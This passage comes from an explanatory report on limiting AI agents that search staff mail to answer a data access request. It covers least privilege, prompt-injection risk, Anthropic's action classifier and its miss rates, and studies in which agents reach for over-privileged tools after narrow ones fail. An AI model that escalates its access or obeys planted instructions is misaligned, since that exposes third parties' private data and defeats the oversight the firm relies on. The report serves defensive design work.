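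## The case for software limits and automated checks

Many security engineers would avoid much of this dispute by relying on reviewers as little as possible. The firm would decide what the agent must never do, then set up its systems so that the agent cannot do it. For example, if the agent cannot send email, it does not matter whether a tired privacy manager would have approved the message. Automated checks would handle routine actions, and people would decide the rest.

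### Limits outside the model

The idea predates AI agents. In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder set out principles for protecting information on shared computers in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. One was least privilege, which they valued mainly because it limits the damage from an accident or error. Another was that a system should refuse access unless a rule grants it. A mistake in such a rule will usually block legitimate access, which a user will complain about, whereas a mistake in a list of prohibitions allows improper access that may go unnoticed.

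Saltzer and Schroeder also defined "confinement", in which a program can use data but cannot release them. The firm wants something similar for Prosser's request, and it could go further by limiting the agent's permissions to the approved search. The privacy manager approved nine mailboxes and a range of dates. The mail system would let the agent read only messages in those mailboxes from those dates, so the agent could not read the finance director's correspondence even if it misunderstood its task.

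*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) explains that setting permissions in advance is usually harder for agents than for ordinary programs. The developer of a phone app knows what the app is for and can list the permissions it needs. An agent receives its task in a sentence or two, and the right permissions change with the task. Access requests are an easier case, because someone already writes down the search parameters. But software enforces that list even when it is wrong. It can keep the agent out of a mailbox that isn't on the list, but it can't add a missing search term such as "the situation downstairs".

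Engineers want these limits to sit outside the language model, which may respond differently to the same input. A guard that refuses improper access 99 per cent of the time still fails 1 per cent of the time, and an attacker can look for those failures. Christodorescu and colleagues doubt that anyone can build provable defences on a component this unpredictable. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), advises designers to concentrate on deterministic safeguards, which follow fixed rules and do not use a language model. The NCSC also wants a model to have no more privileges than the people interacting with it, according to Computer Weekly's *NCSC warns of confusion over true nature of AI prompt injection*. Some risk will remain, and Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks* quotes the agency's advice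 that a language model may be unsuitable for a system that cannot tolerate that risk.

In the documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, Anthropic distinguishes between instructions, which influence what the model tries to do, and the surrounding software, which determines what it can do. Telling an agent not to send email is therefore different from giving it no email tool.

### Private data, untrusted content and a way out

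The software developer Simon Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warns against letting the same agent read private data, read content that an outsider may have written, and communicate externally. Instructions hidden in the outsider's content, known as prompt injection, could then lead the agent to send private data to a stranger. Removing any one of the three abilities prevents this kind of theft. Willison distrusts products that claim to catch 95 per cent of attacks, because a determined attacker will look for one that gets through.

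To do what Prosser asks, the agent has to read staff mail, which contains private data and untrusted content written by outsiders. The firm can therefore remove only the agent's ability to send data outside. It would have to check every tool for that ability, because even one that only loads web pages can send data to an outside server.

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, took this approach in Lockdown Mode, a setting that limits outgoing network requests. It released the setting more widely in June 2026. Willison welcomed it because the limit does not depend on a model's judgement. OpenAI acknowledges that planted instructions can still reach the model and make its answers less accurate. In Prosser's case, such instructions could not cause her file to be sent to anyone, but they could cause the agent to sort a message wrongly.

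Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on Willison's warning and adds a role for people. Until researchers can reliably detect prompt injection, Meta would allow an agent no more than two of three properties in a session:

- It processes untrustworthy input.
- It can reach private data or sensitive systems.
- It can change something or communicate externally.

The last property is broader than Willison's because it covers deleting a file as well as sending one. If a task needs all three properties and the agent cannot start a new session, Meta would not let it operate on its own. A person would have to approve its actions, or the developer would need "another reliable means of validation".

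Meta's main example is an agent that manages an inbox. Its developer could limit it to mail from trusted senders, keep it away from real private data, or have a person check each draft before it writes to strangers. The firm's design resembles the last option. Answering Prosser requires all three properties because her data must eventually leave the firm, and a person takes over at that point.

The rule does not require anyone to approve the search, which changes nothing and sends nothing out. Meta designed the rule to reduce the harm from prompt injection and warns that it does not protect against an agent's own mistakes. An agent could follow the rule and still miss 600 messages. Meta also recognises that a user may confirm a warning without thinking, and it is researching whether other agents could eventually take over some of the supervision.

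### A check before data leave

A complete ban on sending may be too strict for a firm that uses outside services. Navaie, in *From Rights to Runtime*, proposes a gate that checks each transfer before data leave the system. The gate applies three tests:

- **Purpose:** is the use compatible with the purpose the organisation has declared?
- **Necessity:** does that purpose require each item of data?
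- **Destination:** do the rules permit this recipient and region, and is there a legal mechanism for any transfer abroad?

The gate then allows the transfer, allows it with some items removed, or blocks it and gives the reason. If no rule covers the transfer, the gate blocks it. Navaie, a researcher at Lancaster University and the Alan Turing Institute, illustrates this with an agent that books hotels. The rule for this agent lets it send the city, dates and room type only to services in the EU, and requires passport numbers to be removed. If the agent tries to send the city, dates and a passport number to an EU hotel service, the gate removes the number and passes on the rest. If the agent adds a home address, the gate blocks the whole transfer, because the rule does not mention addresses.

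Suppose some messages about Prosser are in Polish and the firm uses a translation service in the UK. The firm's rule could let the agent send the service the text of a message, remove staff numbers and block everything else. The agent could then get a translation, but could not send the same text to a service the firm had not approved. Such rules work best on labelled items, such as a staff number that has its own field. A sentence about a colleague's illness can be anywhere in a message, and the gate cannot remove it unless a person or a model has read the message and marked it.

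Navaie would also strengthen the safeguards as the stakes rise, in tiers similar to those of Fatouros and colleagues. For example, an agent that can change things must pass its transfers through the gate and be audited more often than one that can only read. Memory is optional, visible and limited in time, and deleting an item also removes it from summaries and from partners' systems. These rules would protect Prosser's colleagues, since the agent does not need to keep their correspondence after it has finished with her request.

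The checks take time and computing power, and a faulty gate may stop legitimate work or let violations through. Navaie suggests running it without blocking anything at first, then on a small share of the work, and measuring its precision and recall before relying on it. The article is an opinion piece and reports no results from such a trial.

### Automated review in place of routine prompts

Fixed rules cannot anticipate every action, so Anthropic uses a model to assess many of the actions they do not cover. Claude Code, which writes and runs software, used to ask the user before running most commands. Users approved 97 per cent of these requests but rejected 39 per cent of the plans Claude presented for approval, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). In auto mode, a separate model called a classifier reviews actions in the user's place. Anthropic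 made this mode the default on several subscription plans from 14 August 2026, and in October it announced the same change for most of its Claude apps.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that checks an AI agent's actions before they run. Tools that only read or search files skip this check. Edits inside the user's project also skip it, because the user can review them later in the version history. The classifier assesses everything else, including most commands and web requests. Anthropic shows it the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions but withholds the agent's explanations, so that the agent cannot persuade it to approve something. Anthropic also withholds the material the agent has read, which could contain planted instructions. A fast first stage flags anything doubtful, and a slower second stage reconsiders those flags.

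The classifier has to assess whether an action is dangerous and whether the user authorised it. Its rules cover destroying data or sending it out, weakening security, trusting unknown sources, and bypassing review or interfering with other people's work. Authorisation is harder to assess. A user who asks the agent to clean up old versions of some code has not necessarily agreed to a mass deletion.

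When the classifier blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer approach or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the software returns to manual approval, or stops the agent if no one is available to approve actions. Anthropic designed the classifier never to approve some actions, such as sending code or passwords to an outside destination. To take one of these actions, a user has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves. Because the classifier is a model, Anthropic tells organisations to put anything that must never happen into deny rules, which the software applies before it consults the classifier.

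In an early test on 52 real actions that went beyond what users had wanted, the classifier missed 17 per cent. In most of these misses, it detected the danger but wrongly counted something the user had said as consent. It wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent of 10,000 ordinary actions. After tests by the AI safety company Apollo Research, Anthropic gave the classifier more information about its surroundings, and its miss rate on artificial attacks fell from 12 to 7 per cent. In a separate evaluation that Anthropic commissioned, none of 720 prompt-injection attempts succeeded against Claude models running in auto mode.

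Willison accepts that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions. But he notes that it missed 11 per cent of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment with paid testers, and he wants more independent confirmation. He would prefer to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm. Anthropic still advises users to personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

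A classifier of this kind would add little in Prosser's case. The agent's searches would run unchecked because they only read data, and a person already releases the package. The classifier could help between the searches and the release, for example by stopping the agent from copying messages out of its workspace.

### Rules that users write in advance

An organisation could also let its staff write the rules. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this with 113 people from outside the software industry. Each supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond the task, for example by reading recent bank transactions. One group decided on every action. A second group decided only on the actions that a model referred to them, which included all seven that went beyond the task. The third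 group wrote rules first, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

Participants who wrote rules blocked about 40 per cent of the unwanted actions, compared with 60 per cent for those who decided on everything and 54 per cent for those who had help from the model. After Yan corrected for multiple comparisons, only the gap between the rule-writers and those who decided on everything remained statistically reliable. The rule-writers had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still made most decisions themselves during the day. Of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead, they had approved 133 when asked, and the other 15 ran automatically. Writing rules reduced the average number of prompts from 18 to about 11 but did not reliably save time overall. Participants in all three groups reported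 feeling in control.

The assistant was simulated, and no real money or data was at stake. The categories were also broad, and "ask" may have seemed the sensible choice to participants who did not know what would come up that day. Yan added participants to the rule-writing group after the other groups were complete, though the result was similar without them. The study cannot show why rule-writers approved more of what they were asked about.

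The simulation does show that a rule limits an agent only if it gives a definite answer in advance. "Never" for private information would have blocked two unwanted actions and no necessary ones, yet 23 of the 35 rule-writers chose "ask". A compliance team knows its work better than these participants knew theirs. Before any request arrives, it can decide that the agent must never delete a message or send anything to an address that staff have not verified, but whether to disclose an email that mentions a lawyer depends on the email.

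### Exemptions nobody has written down

A data protection lawyer might object that the hardest decisions depend on facts that no rule or message states. Suppose Prosser's manager wrote to a personnel officer in December: "Helen: I'd go to twelve, but start at eight." The specialist can ask what this means and learn that the firm was negotiating a settlement with Prosser and the figures were in thousands of pounds, so an exemption may apply. A classifier has only the message and whatever background the firm has given it. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* acknowledges a similar weakness in its classifier, which may allow a risky action if the user's intention is unclear or the classifier has too little information about the environment. A classifier also cannot take legal responsibility for a disclosure, so if the firm sends Prosser the message by mistake, a person will have to explain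 why.

Engineers can reply that they never proposed giving a classifier that responsibility. The firm remains the controller, and Navaie wants a person with the necessary information and authority to decide before any action with a legal or similarly significant effect. The firm can also turn part of an exemption into a rule, such as sending the specialist every message to or from its lawyers and everything the personnel officers wrote about Prosser during the settlement talks. The specialist could spend more time on those messages if software handled the routine approvals.

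This answers the point about responsibility but only part of the point about exemptions, because someone at the firm has to remember the settlement talks and write the rule. For any exemption nobody anticipated, the engineers depend on the same specialist whose reliability critics of human checkpoints doubt.

### Where the three views part

Engineers value read-only access because it works whether or not anyone is paying attention. Supporters of fixed decision points see it as a precaution that still leaves the important decisions to people. A critic of checkpoints would add that it may give managers false confidence in a search that was too narrow from the start. How much it should reassure managers depends on what it prevents.

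Another disagreement is about what people can judge. The common design assumes that the privacy manager can recognise an inadequate search from its parameters, but Green's evidence on predictions gives reason to doubt this. Meta's rule would let the search run and bring in a person when the agent is about to act on the outside world. All three views leave some judgement of the output to a specialist, but they differ on how many errors that specialist is likely to catch.

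An activity log can record both human decisions and what the software allowed or blocked. Supporters of checkpoints would use it to show that a named person made each decision, while engineers would use it to show that the software's limits worked. Elish's work suggests that the log could instead serve mainly to identify someone to blame.

Everyone accepts that the firm must answer to Prosser, but people disagree about who within the firm should be responsible. Under the common design, it is the privacy manager and the specialist, while Elish would also look at the people who set up their work. If the firm relies mainly on software limits, much depends on the person who wrote the agent's permissions, perhaps an IT administrator who has never heard of Prosser.

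## What read-only access prevents, and what it does not

Read-only access protects the integrity of records, meaning that they stay complete and unaltered. It does much less to protect their confidentiality, meaning that only people entitled to see them can do so. The ICO's *A guide to the data protection principles* lists integrity and confidentiality as a single principle, also called security, so an organisation can easily assume that a control that protects one also protects the other.

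### Unaltered records and private records

If a read-only agent misunderstands Prosser's request, the archive is unchanged and the firm can run the search again. But read-only access protects only the originals, and Prosser receives copies that the agent has marked up. If the agent drops a paragraph while marking a redaction, that paragraph will be missing from her package, even though the archive still has the full email. Ordinary software could compare each copy with its original and flag any difference that is not a redaction.

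Confidentiality is harder to protect with read-only access. A read-only agent can open a colleague's correspondence about an illness and quote it in a summary for the privacy manager, who had no reason to know about it. Everything the agent reads also goes to the language model, which often runs on another company's servers. Agents built on several models may pass data to model providers and tool vendors that the customer never vetted (Mondaq, 2026). Agents that read untrusted text have also leaked data in production.

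A loss of confidentiality can be harder to undo than a loss of integrity. The firm can probably restore a deleted email from a backup, but it cannot make the privacy manager forget a colleague's diagnosis. Engineers overlook this difference when they treat every read as less risky than every write.

### Where the firm can enforce the limit

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) reviews 89 sources on how to control what agents do. It describes six places where software can check an agent's action before it happens, from a guard beside the model to the service that holds the data. A check close to the model can take more of the task into account but is easier for the agent to bypass than one close to the data, which often has only the account name to go on. The firm has four main options for Prosser's request: an instruction to the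 model, the list of tools, the account the agent uses to log in, and the network.

An instruction such as "do not change or delete anything" is the easiest control to set up and the weakest. Surapani and colleagues do not count it as enforcement. An instruction cannot stop an agent that tries to delete a message, and it produces no record of a decision to allow or refuse the action. Developers can train a model to put its operator's instructions above text it finds in documents, which makes it break those instructions less often. But nobody can verify that the model will follow them whatever it reads, and the agent may read thousands of messages.

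Removing the delete and send tools from the agent's list is a stronger safeguard, but the remaining tools may do more than their names suggest. A tool called "search mail" might accept any database command, including a delete command. Opening a message in ordinary mail software can also mark it as read, which changes the record slightly. Surapani and colleagues therefore want organisations to verify what each tool can do instead of trusting its description, and to check again when the tool changes.

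The account's permissions matter most for keeping records unaltered. If the agent's mail account is read-only, the server rejects a delete command whichever tool sent it. The server can also restrict the account to certain mailboxes. But it cannot check why the agent is requesting a message, so within those mailboxes it allows a search for office gossip just as it allows a search for Prosser's data.

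A network rule can block every connection from the agent's machine except those to the firm's own systems and the model provider. This removes most of the agent's ability to communicate externally, one of the abilities that Willison and Meta warn against combining. It does not limit how much the agent reads.

The firm can combine the account, the tool list and the network rule. An instruction is still worth adding, because an agent that usually follows it will attempt fewer actions that the other controls have to block.

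### Five levels of least privilege

An agent that can only read may still have far more access than it needs. Surapani and colleagues divide least privilege into five levels: tool inventory, invocation, argument, data and delegation.

**Tool inventory** is the set of tools the agent can see. For Prosser's request, the agent needs to look up her personnel file and search the mail and chat systems, but it does not need the payroll system or the security cameras. The inventory can also grow unnoticed. If the IT department connects the agent to a document store for another project, the agent can read that store for Prosser's request too, even though nobody has reconsidered her request. Surapani and colleagues say that adding a tool should require fresh approval or new limits.

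At the level of **invocation**, the firm asks whether the current step needs a particular tool. The agent needs mail search while searching but not while redacting, so software can withdraw the tool between those stages. If a message it is redacting contains a planted instruction to look up the finance director's salary, the agent has no search tool to use.

The **argument** level limits what the agent can ask a tool for. A search for "Prosser" in her manager's mailbox, within the approved dates, should go through. A search for "grievance" should not, because it would return other people's grievances. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection*, by the Spanish data protection regulator (AEPD, 2026), warns that an organisation may breach data minimisation rules if it does not filter these arguments to limit the amount and type of data the agent reaches.

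Limits on **data** apply to what the tool sends back. In Ashfords' example of a spreadsheet of staff sickness absences, the tool could return only Prosser's row. The AEPD gives a similar example, in which an organisation wants to know whether an employee is on an event's guest list. The organisation could download the list, or it could ask the organiser about that one employee and avoid handling everyone else's data.

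Suppose the agent delegates the translation of the Polish messages about Prosser to a sub-agent. The sub-agent needs the text of those messages, but not a login for nine mailboxes. Surapani and colleagues warn that the limits on a task can get lost as one agent summarises it for the next. The last system then receives a valid login with no indication of what the person who started the task had allowed.

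Even if the firm gets all five levels right for each call, the combined results may reveal too much. The agent could infer that a colleague is ill from a diary blocked out every Thursday afternoon, absence records showing a phased return to work and an email mentioning a lift from the hospital, even if no single record mentions an illness. Surapani and colleagues call this aggregation inference and found no settled remedy for it. The ICO's *Data protection and privacy risks* adds that an agent may infer sensitive information, such as details of someone's health, even when its task does not involve any.

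### Reading is already processing

Engineers commonly let AI agents read data without human approval. *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, guidance from the cloud provider Amazon Web Services (AWS), recommends a baseline in which read-only operations need no approval, one reviewer approves low-risk changes, and payments, deletions and messages to outsiders need stricter approval. AWS wants to keep reviewers' attention for decisions where their judgement changes the outcome.

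Reading personal data counts as processing under data protection law, as changing it does. Article 4 of the *United Kingdom General Data Protection Regulation* (2016) defines processing as any operation performed on personal data, and its examples include retrieval, consultation and use as well as alteration and erasure. When the agent opens an email about Prosser, the firm is therefore processing her data, just as it would be if a member of staff opened it.

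The same article defines a personal data breach to include unauthorised access and disclosure. Reading data can therefore be a breach even if no record changes, for example if the agent gets past a security control and opens a mailbox that the firm had closed to it. If the firm had given the agent access to the mailbox, the more obvious problem would be that the agent had more access than the task required.

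Two principles limit that access. Data minimisation requires personal data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for the purpose. Purpose limitation requires an organisation to collect data for specified purposes and not later use the data in ways that conflict with them, as Ireland's Data Protection Commission explains in *Principles of Data Protection*.

Suppose the firm has 400 staff, and the IT department gives the agent read-only access to every mailbox because that is quicker than listing nine. The agent searches them all for "Helen" and opens several messages about Helen Marsh in accounts, including one about her diabetes. It correctly leaves these out because they concern someone else. No record has changed, and Prosser's package is correct. But the firm has processed health data about a woman unconnected to the request, which it could have avoided by limiting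 the search.

The AEPD lists the exposure of third parties who appear in emails among the consequences of poorly set access. The ICO says organisations should not give an agent access to information "just because it might be useful in the future". The ICO's *Tech futures agentic AI* also gives agents connected to databases they do not need as an example of poor implementation that increases the risk of harm.

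An agent with the right amount of access can still break purpose limitation. Suppose it can read only the nine approved mailboxes, and after the search a director asks it which colleagues took Prosser's side in her grievance. The agent could answer by reading alone. The firm opened those mailboxes to meet a legal duty to Prosser and would now be using them to identify her supporters. ITPro's *What happens to consent when the keys are handed to machines?* describes a similar problem across two systems. An agent may have permission to read customer records and write to a marketing platform, but moving the data from one to the other uses it in a way nobody agreed to.

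A person does not have to approve every read. The ICO lists asking for permission before an agent opens personal data as one possible control, alongside masking and careful selection of databases. The AWS baseline can therefore be lawful if someone has first decided what the agent may read and for what purpose. The baseline is a good rule for deciding when to interrupt a reviewer, but it does not justify giving an agent access to everything.

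AWS also advises organisations to classify an operation by the resource involved as well as the type of action, and to consider signals such as unusual frequency, which allows stricter controls on some reads. The firm could let the agent consult the staff phone list freely but require approval to open a personnel officer's mailbox. AWS says fixed rules should determine the final classification, because planted text could cause a language model to classify a risky request as harmless. The AEPD similarly suggests human approval when an agent tries to reach a system outside its usual work.

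### When agents choose broader tools than they need

*When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, June 2026) tested whether agents with several tools choose the narrowest one that works, using eleven models and 544 simulated tasks. In one illustration, a user asks about a calendar entry. One tool reads only the calendar, while another also opens the user's email and files. Both tools only read data, so limiting the agent to read-only access would not affect which one it chooses.

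Each task came with six tools, three narrow and three with greater privileges, and any one of them could complete the task. The researchers made the narrow tools fail at first with temporary faults, such as a connection error, and gave the agent up to five turns. Their main measure was the share of tasks in which the agent used a higher-privilege tool before trying all the narrow ones.

The results ranged from 2.6 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 64.9 per cent for Qwen3-8B, a small model that anyone can download. Six of the eleven models exceeded 30 per cent. In the 99 tasks where the danger was exposing more data than necessary, which are the closest to Prosser's case, the results ranged from 1.0 to 54.5 per cent.

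Failures of narrow tools made a large difference to how often GPT-5.2 used a more powerful tool too early. It did so in 53 of the 544 tasks. In five of these it did so on its first move, in 13 after trying one narrow tool, and in 35 after trying two. In Prosser's case, a search of the nine mailboxes might time out, and an agent that could also search the whole archive might do that instead.

Training a model to refuse harmful requests did not reliably reduce its early use of powerful tools. One such method sharply reduced harmful behaviour in Qwen2.5-7B, but the model's rate of early use rose from 50 to 61 per cent. Training aimed directly at early use worked better, reducing the rate for Qwen3-8B from 65 to 27 per cent. A written instruction to follow least privilege also helped, but less once tools began to fail.

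In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) tried a simpler remedy in October. They ran the same 544 tasks on eight models, but labelled each tool's description with the tool's class (read, write or administer) and a privilege cost from 1 to 10. The software did not enforce the labels, so the agent could ignore them.

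Labels reduced early use of powerful tools in seven of the eight models, by up to 19.3 percentage points. Irrelevant labels in the same format, which gave response times, did not reduce it in any model. But most models that tried more of the narrow tools first still went on to use a powerful one, even though every narrow tool would have worked on a second attempt. The results for Qwen3.5-397B, which improved the most, show this difference between delaying the use of a powerful tool and avoiding it.

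| What the agent received | Used a powerful tool before trying every narrow one | Used a powerful tool at any point | Finished without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 38.4% | 77.2% | 18.8% |
| Labels | 19.1% | 73.0% | 21.5% |
| Instruction to follow least privilege | 9.9% | 53.5% | 39.5% |
| Labels and instruction | 2.9% | 39.3% | 51.1% |

GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 finished more tasks without a powerful tool when they had the instruction alone than when they had the combination. Without help, Claude rarely used a powerful tool, but it completed only 20 per cent of the tasks. It usually tried each narrow tool once, then stopped and reported the failure. This counted against it in the test, but for a compliance team it may be the right response to a failed search.

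The firm could label its own tools, but the class alone would not help much, because a nine-mailbox search and a whole-archive search are both "read" and differ only in cost. In a smaller test of 100 tasks, showing the class without the cost had almost no effect on one of the two models that Parkinson and colleagues compared.

Both studies used simulated tools and scripted failures, and some of the models have newer versions that may choose better. Parkinson and colleagues still conclude that labels cannot replace enforcement. For Prosser's request, the firm can avoid the problem by not giving the agent a whole-archive search. If the narrow search keeps failing, the agent then has to stop and report the failure.

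### An access grant for Prosser's request

The firm can write these limits into an access grant, a record of what the agent may access and for how long. It issues a new grant for each request, so the agent has no standing access to staff mail.

| Part of the grant | Setting | Where the firm enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| Mailboxes and chats | The nine people approved for this request, read-only | The agent's account on the mail and chat servers |
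| Dates | Prosser's first day to 12 January | The mail and chat servers |
| Masked fields | Bank details and National Insurance number in her personnel file, and other people's rows in the absence spreadsheet | The tools that return the data |
| Expiry | 6 pm on 22 January, or the end of the search if that comes sooner | The login system and both servers |
| Outbound channel | No email or web tools, and no connections except to the systems in the grant, the workspace and the model provider | The tool list and the network |
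| Sub-agents | The text of messages that need translation, but no login | The software that runs the agents |

Prosser has a right to a copy of her own bank details, so a member of staff adds them to the package after the agent has finished. The agent only needs to detect that the field exists. Masking is less useful for email text, which has no labelled fields.

Surapani and colleagues point out that a login can remain valid after its task is finished, or expire halfway through and interrupt the work. ITPro reports that an agent's credentials may also remain valid for hours after someone withdraws its permission. The IT department should therefore try the old login on the evening of 22 January and confirm that both servers reject it. If the specialist later wants another search, the privacy manager issues a new grant.

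By then the agent's workspace holds copies of the 4,000 messages the search returned. The grant does not cover these copies, so the firm needs separate rules on who can open them and when to delete them. It could delete the 1,600 irrelevant ones soon after the specialist confirms the sorting, and keep the others until it has answered Prosser and dealt with any complaint.

The model provider is an exception to the ban on outbound connections. Unless the firm runs the model on its own machines, the text of every message the agent reads goes to the provider. The AEPD treats an outside service that receives personal data this way as a processor, a company that handles data on the controller's behalf. The firm therefore needs a contract with the provider, and Mondaq recommends that such contracts forbid training models on the data and require deletion on request.

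The firm could narrow the agent's access further by letting it open only messages that contain an approved search term. That would protect the privacy of Prosser's colleagues, but the agent could not find the messages about "the situation downstairs". If it could read everything in the nine mailboxes, it might work out from context that the phrase meant Prosser, but it would also read years of unrelated correspondence.

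Data minimisation requires data to be adequate for the purpose as well as limited to it, so it does not automatically favour the narrower grant. A search that misses 600 of 3,000 relevant messages may not be adequate. As a compromise, the firm could let the agent read every message from the months of the grievance, when colleagues were most likely to discuss Prosser without naming her. For the years before, the agent could read only messages with a matching term.

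## Can a person judge a search before it runs?

The privacy manager approved the search for Prosser's request before he had seen any results, and the access grant enforces that search. He knew the firm well enough to judge where to look, but he could only guess how nine people had written about Prosser over six years.

### What the approver should see

Instead of a bare list of terms, the approval screen for Prosser's request could show this:

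| Part of the search | What the agent proposes | Its reason |
|---|---|---|
| Systems | Personnel file, mail archive, chat system | These hold data on former dispatch staff |
| People | Prosser, her manager, two personnel officers, five colleagues | They worked with her or handled her grievance |
| Name variants | "Prosser", "Helen", "Hels" | Her colleagues used these names in messages to her |
| Dates | Her first day to 12 January | This covers her employment, the grievance and the period up to her request |
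| Other terms | None; a message matches if it contains any one of the names | Requiring a second word would lose relevant messages |
| Exclusions | "HP"; the payroll system | "HP" returns messages about printers; staff will export her pay records separately |
| Expected results | About 4,000 messages, with counts for each term, mailbox and month | A trial run produced these counts |

The privacy manager can check each reason against what he knows. If the agent chose the five colleagues because they shared an office with Prosser, he may remember a sixth who moved out in the spring. Designers can require an agent to give such reasons. In *Rethinking Agentic Search with Pi-Serini* (2026), a search agent's instructions require a specific reason of under 100 words with every search. But *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review* (2026), a law journal article, warns that the reason a model gives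 for classifying a document may not be why it chose that classification.

The agent has to run the search to produce the expected numbers, so the firm must allow a trial run before approval. The trial can return counts without showing anyone the messages. A very high count suggests that a term is too broad, as "HP" was. A low count may mean that the search is missing relevant messages. If a colleague mentioned Prosser by name 40 times a month until the grievance and twice a month during it, the privacy manager should ask what that colleague was calling her instead.

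*The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, published by ACEDS, an association for specialists in electronic disclosure, suggests that people who receive documents in litigation use AI to find similar gaps in dates and volumes. The firm can look for these gaps before it sends any documents.

### Where to look: *Ashley v HMRC*

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 added Article 15(1A) to the UK GDPR. It entitles Prosser only to what the firm can provide after a "reasonable and proportionate search". Parliament backdated the provision to 1 January 2024, according to DAC Beachcroft's *From DSARs to data protection complaints*. The ICO's guidance already used this standard, and Northdoor's *DSARs and the Reasonable and Proportionate Search Standard* warns against treating the change as a relaxation of the rules.

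The law firm Wiggin lists four factors that the ICO tells organisations to consider when judging whether a search is proportionate: the circumstances of the request, the volume of information to search, the difficulty of finding it and the fundamental nature of the right of access. None of them sets a minimum level of recall. An organisation that calls a search disproportionate must be able to show why.

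In *Michael Ashley v The Commissioners for HMRC* (2025), the High Court decided a dispute about how far a search had to go. HMRC, the UK's tax authority, had concluded that Ashley, the founder of Sports Direct, had sold 32 properties for more than they were worth and owed about £13.6 million in tax. In September 2022 his solicitors asked for "any and all data held in relation to HMRC's enquiry" that concerned him. HMRC withdrew its conclusion about the tax the following month.

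HMRC searched the folder of more than 1,000 documents that its compliance department for wealthy taxpayers kept on the enquiry. It did not search the records of the Valuation Office Agency, a part of HMRC that had valued all 32 properties. HMRC argued that the request covered only the compliance department, because the solicitors had emailed it to two people there. It also argued that searching the agency's records would take disproportionate effort. When the agency did search them in 2024, its staff spent about 185 hours finding and preparing Ashley's data.

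The High Court rejected both arguments in January 2025. The wording of the request was broad, and HMRC could not narrow it by pointing to its own practice of handling the agency's requests separately. HMRC had to prove that the effort was disproportionate, and it had not. The agency had played an important part in the enquiry and held a substantial amount of Ashley's data. The compliance department had spent much of its 150 hours doing the job wrongly. The judge also repeated an earlier ruling that organisations can be expected to design their systems so that they can carry out most such searches.

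HMRC did not consider at the time whether searching the agency would be disproportionate. A reasoned assessment then would probably have helped its case. Osborne Clarke's *English High Court ruling highlights five key lessons handling data subject access* therefore advises organisations to log their key decisions and be open with the requester about the search.

An attentive approver could have caught HMRC's omission, because anyone familiar with the enquiry knew who had valued the properties. Similarly, if an outside consultant investigated Prosser's grievance for the firm, the privacy manager can tell without reading any messages that the consultant's file is an obvious place to look.

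He may find it harder to check an assumption about how people keep records. HMRC did not search individual email accounts because staff were supposed to save every relevant email in the shared folder. The judge did not have to decide whether that was good enough, because Ashley had reserved the point for later. By then, HMRC was understood to have deleted the account of the officer who had taken over the enquiry. If Prosser's former employer relies on a similar rule, it can compare one mailbox with the folder before the privacy manager approves the search.

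### Why words are harder to judge than places

Once the firm has chosen the right places, recall and precision show how well the search works within them:

Recall = relevant records returned ÷ all relevant records

Precision = relevant records returned ÷ all records returned

The specialist can calculate a search's precision by reading the records it returned. Recall also depends on how many relevant records the search missed, which nobody has counted.

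Blair and Maron (1985), in *An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System*, showed how far experts can misjudge recall. They studied an IBM search system that lawyers were using to defend a large corporate lawsuit. It held just under 40,000 documents, about 350,000 pages. The two principal defence lawyers wrote 51 requests for information. Two paralegals who knew the case turned each request into searches and sent back the documents they found. The lawyers judged these and could ask for more searching as often as they liked. They had said they needed at least 75 per cent of the relevant documents, and each search ended only when the lawyer stated in writing that it had met that standard.

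Blair and Maron then took random samples from parts of the unreturned documents where they expected to find relevant ones. They mixed the samples into the lawyers' work without saying where the documents came from. For the 40 requests they measured, precision averaged 79 per cent and recall 20 per cent. Recall for individual requests ranged from 2.8 to 78.7 per cent. The recall figures are upper limits, because Blair and Maron did not count relevant documents outside the parts they sampled.

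The lawyers were careful, and very consistent when they judged the same documents twice. They could recognise a relevant document but could not predict its wording. One request was for everything about an accident. People who criticised the company wrote "accident", while those who might have been to blame wrote "unfortunate situation" or "difficulty". The minutes of one meeting began with the remark that everyone knew why they were there. For another request, the searchers had used three key terms, and Blair and Maron found 26 more that led to relevant documents.

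In a small test on five requests, a lawyer ran the searches instead of a paralegal. Average recall was 15.2 per cent, compared with 10.7 per cent for the paralegals, but the difference was not statistically significant.

How a search combines its terms also matters. Suppose 70 per cent of the relevant messages about Prosser contain "Helen" and 60 per cent contain "grievance". If the two words occur independently, a search that requires both finds 42 per cent of the relevant messages (0.7 × 0.6), while one that accepts either finds 88 per cent (1 − 0.3 × 0.4). A reviewer who saw only a list of the words could not tell the two searches apart. Blair and Maron's searchers often required four or five terms at once, because a single term could return more than 10,000 documents.

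The experiment covered one lawsuit and one system, and most of the requests were about subjects rather than people. A person's name is a better search term than "accident", so recall for Prosser's request should be higher than 20 per cent. But the lawyers judged each search after reading its results and revising it, often several times, while the privacy manager has to judge his from a list before it runs.

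### Whether language models search better

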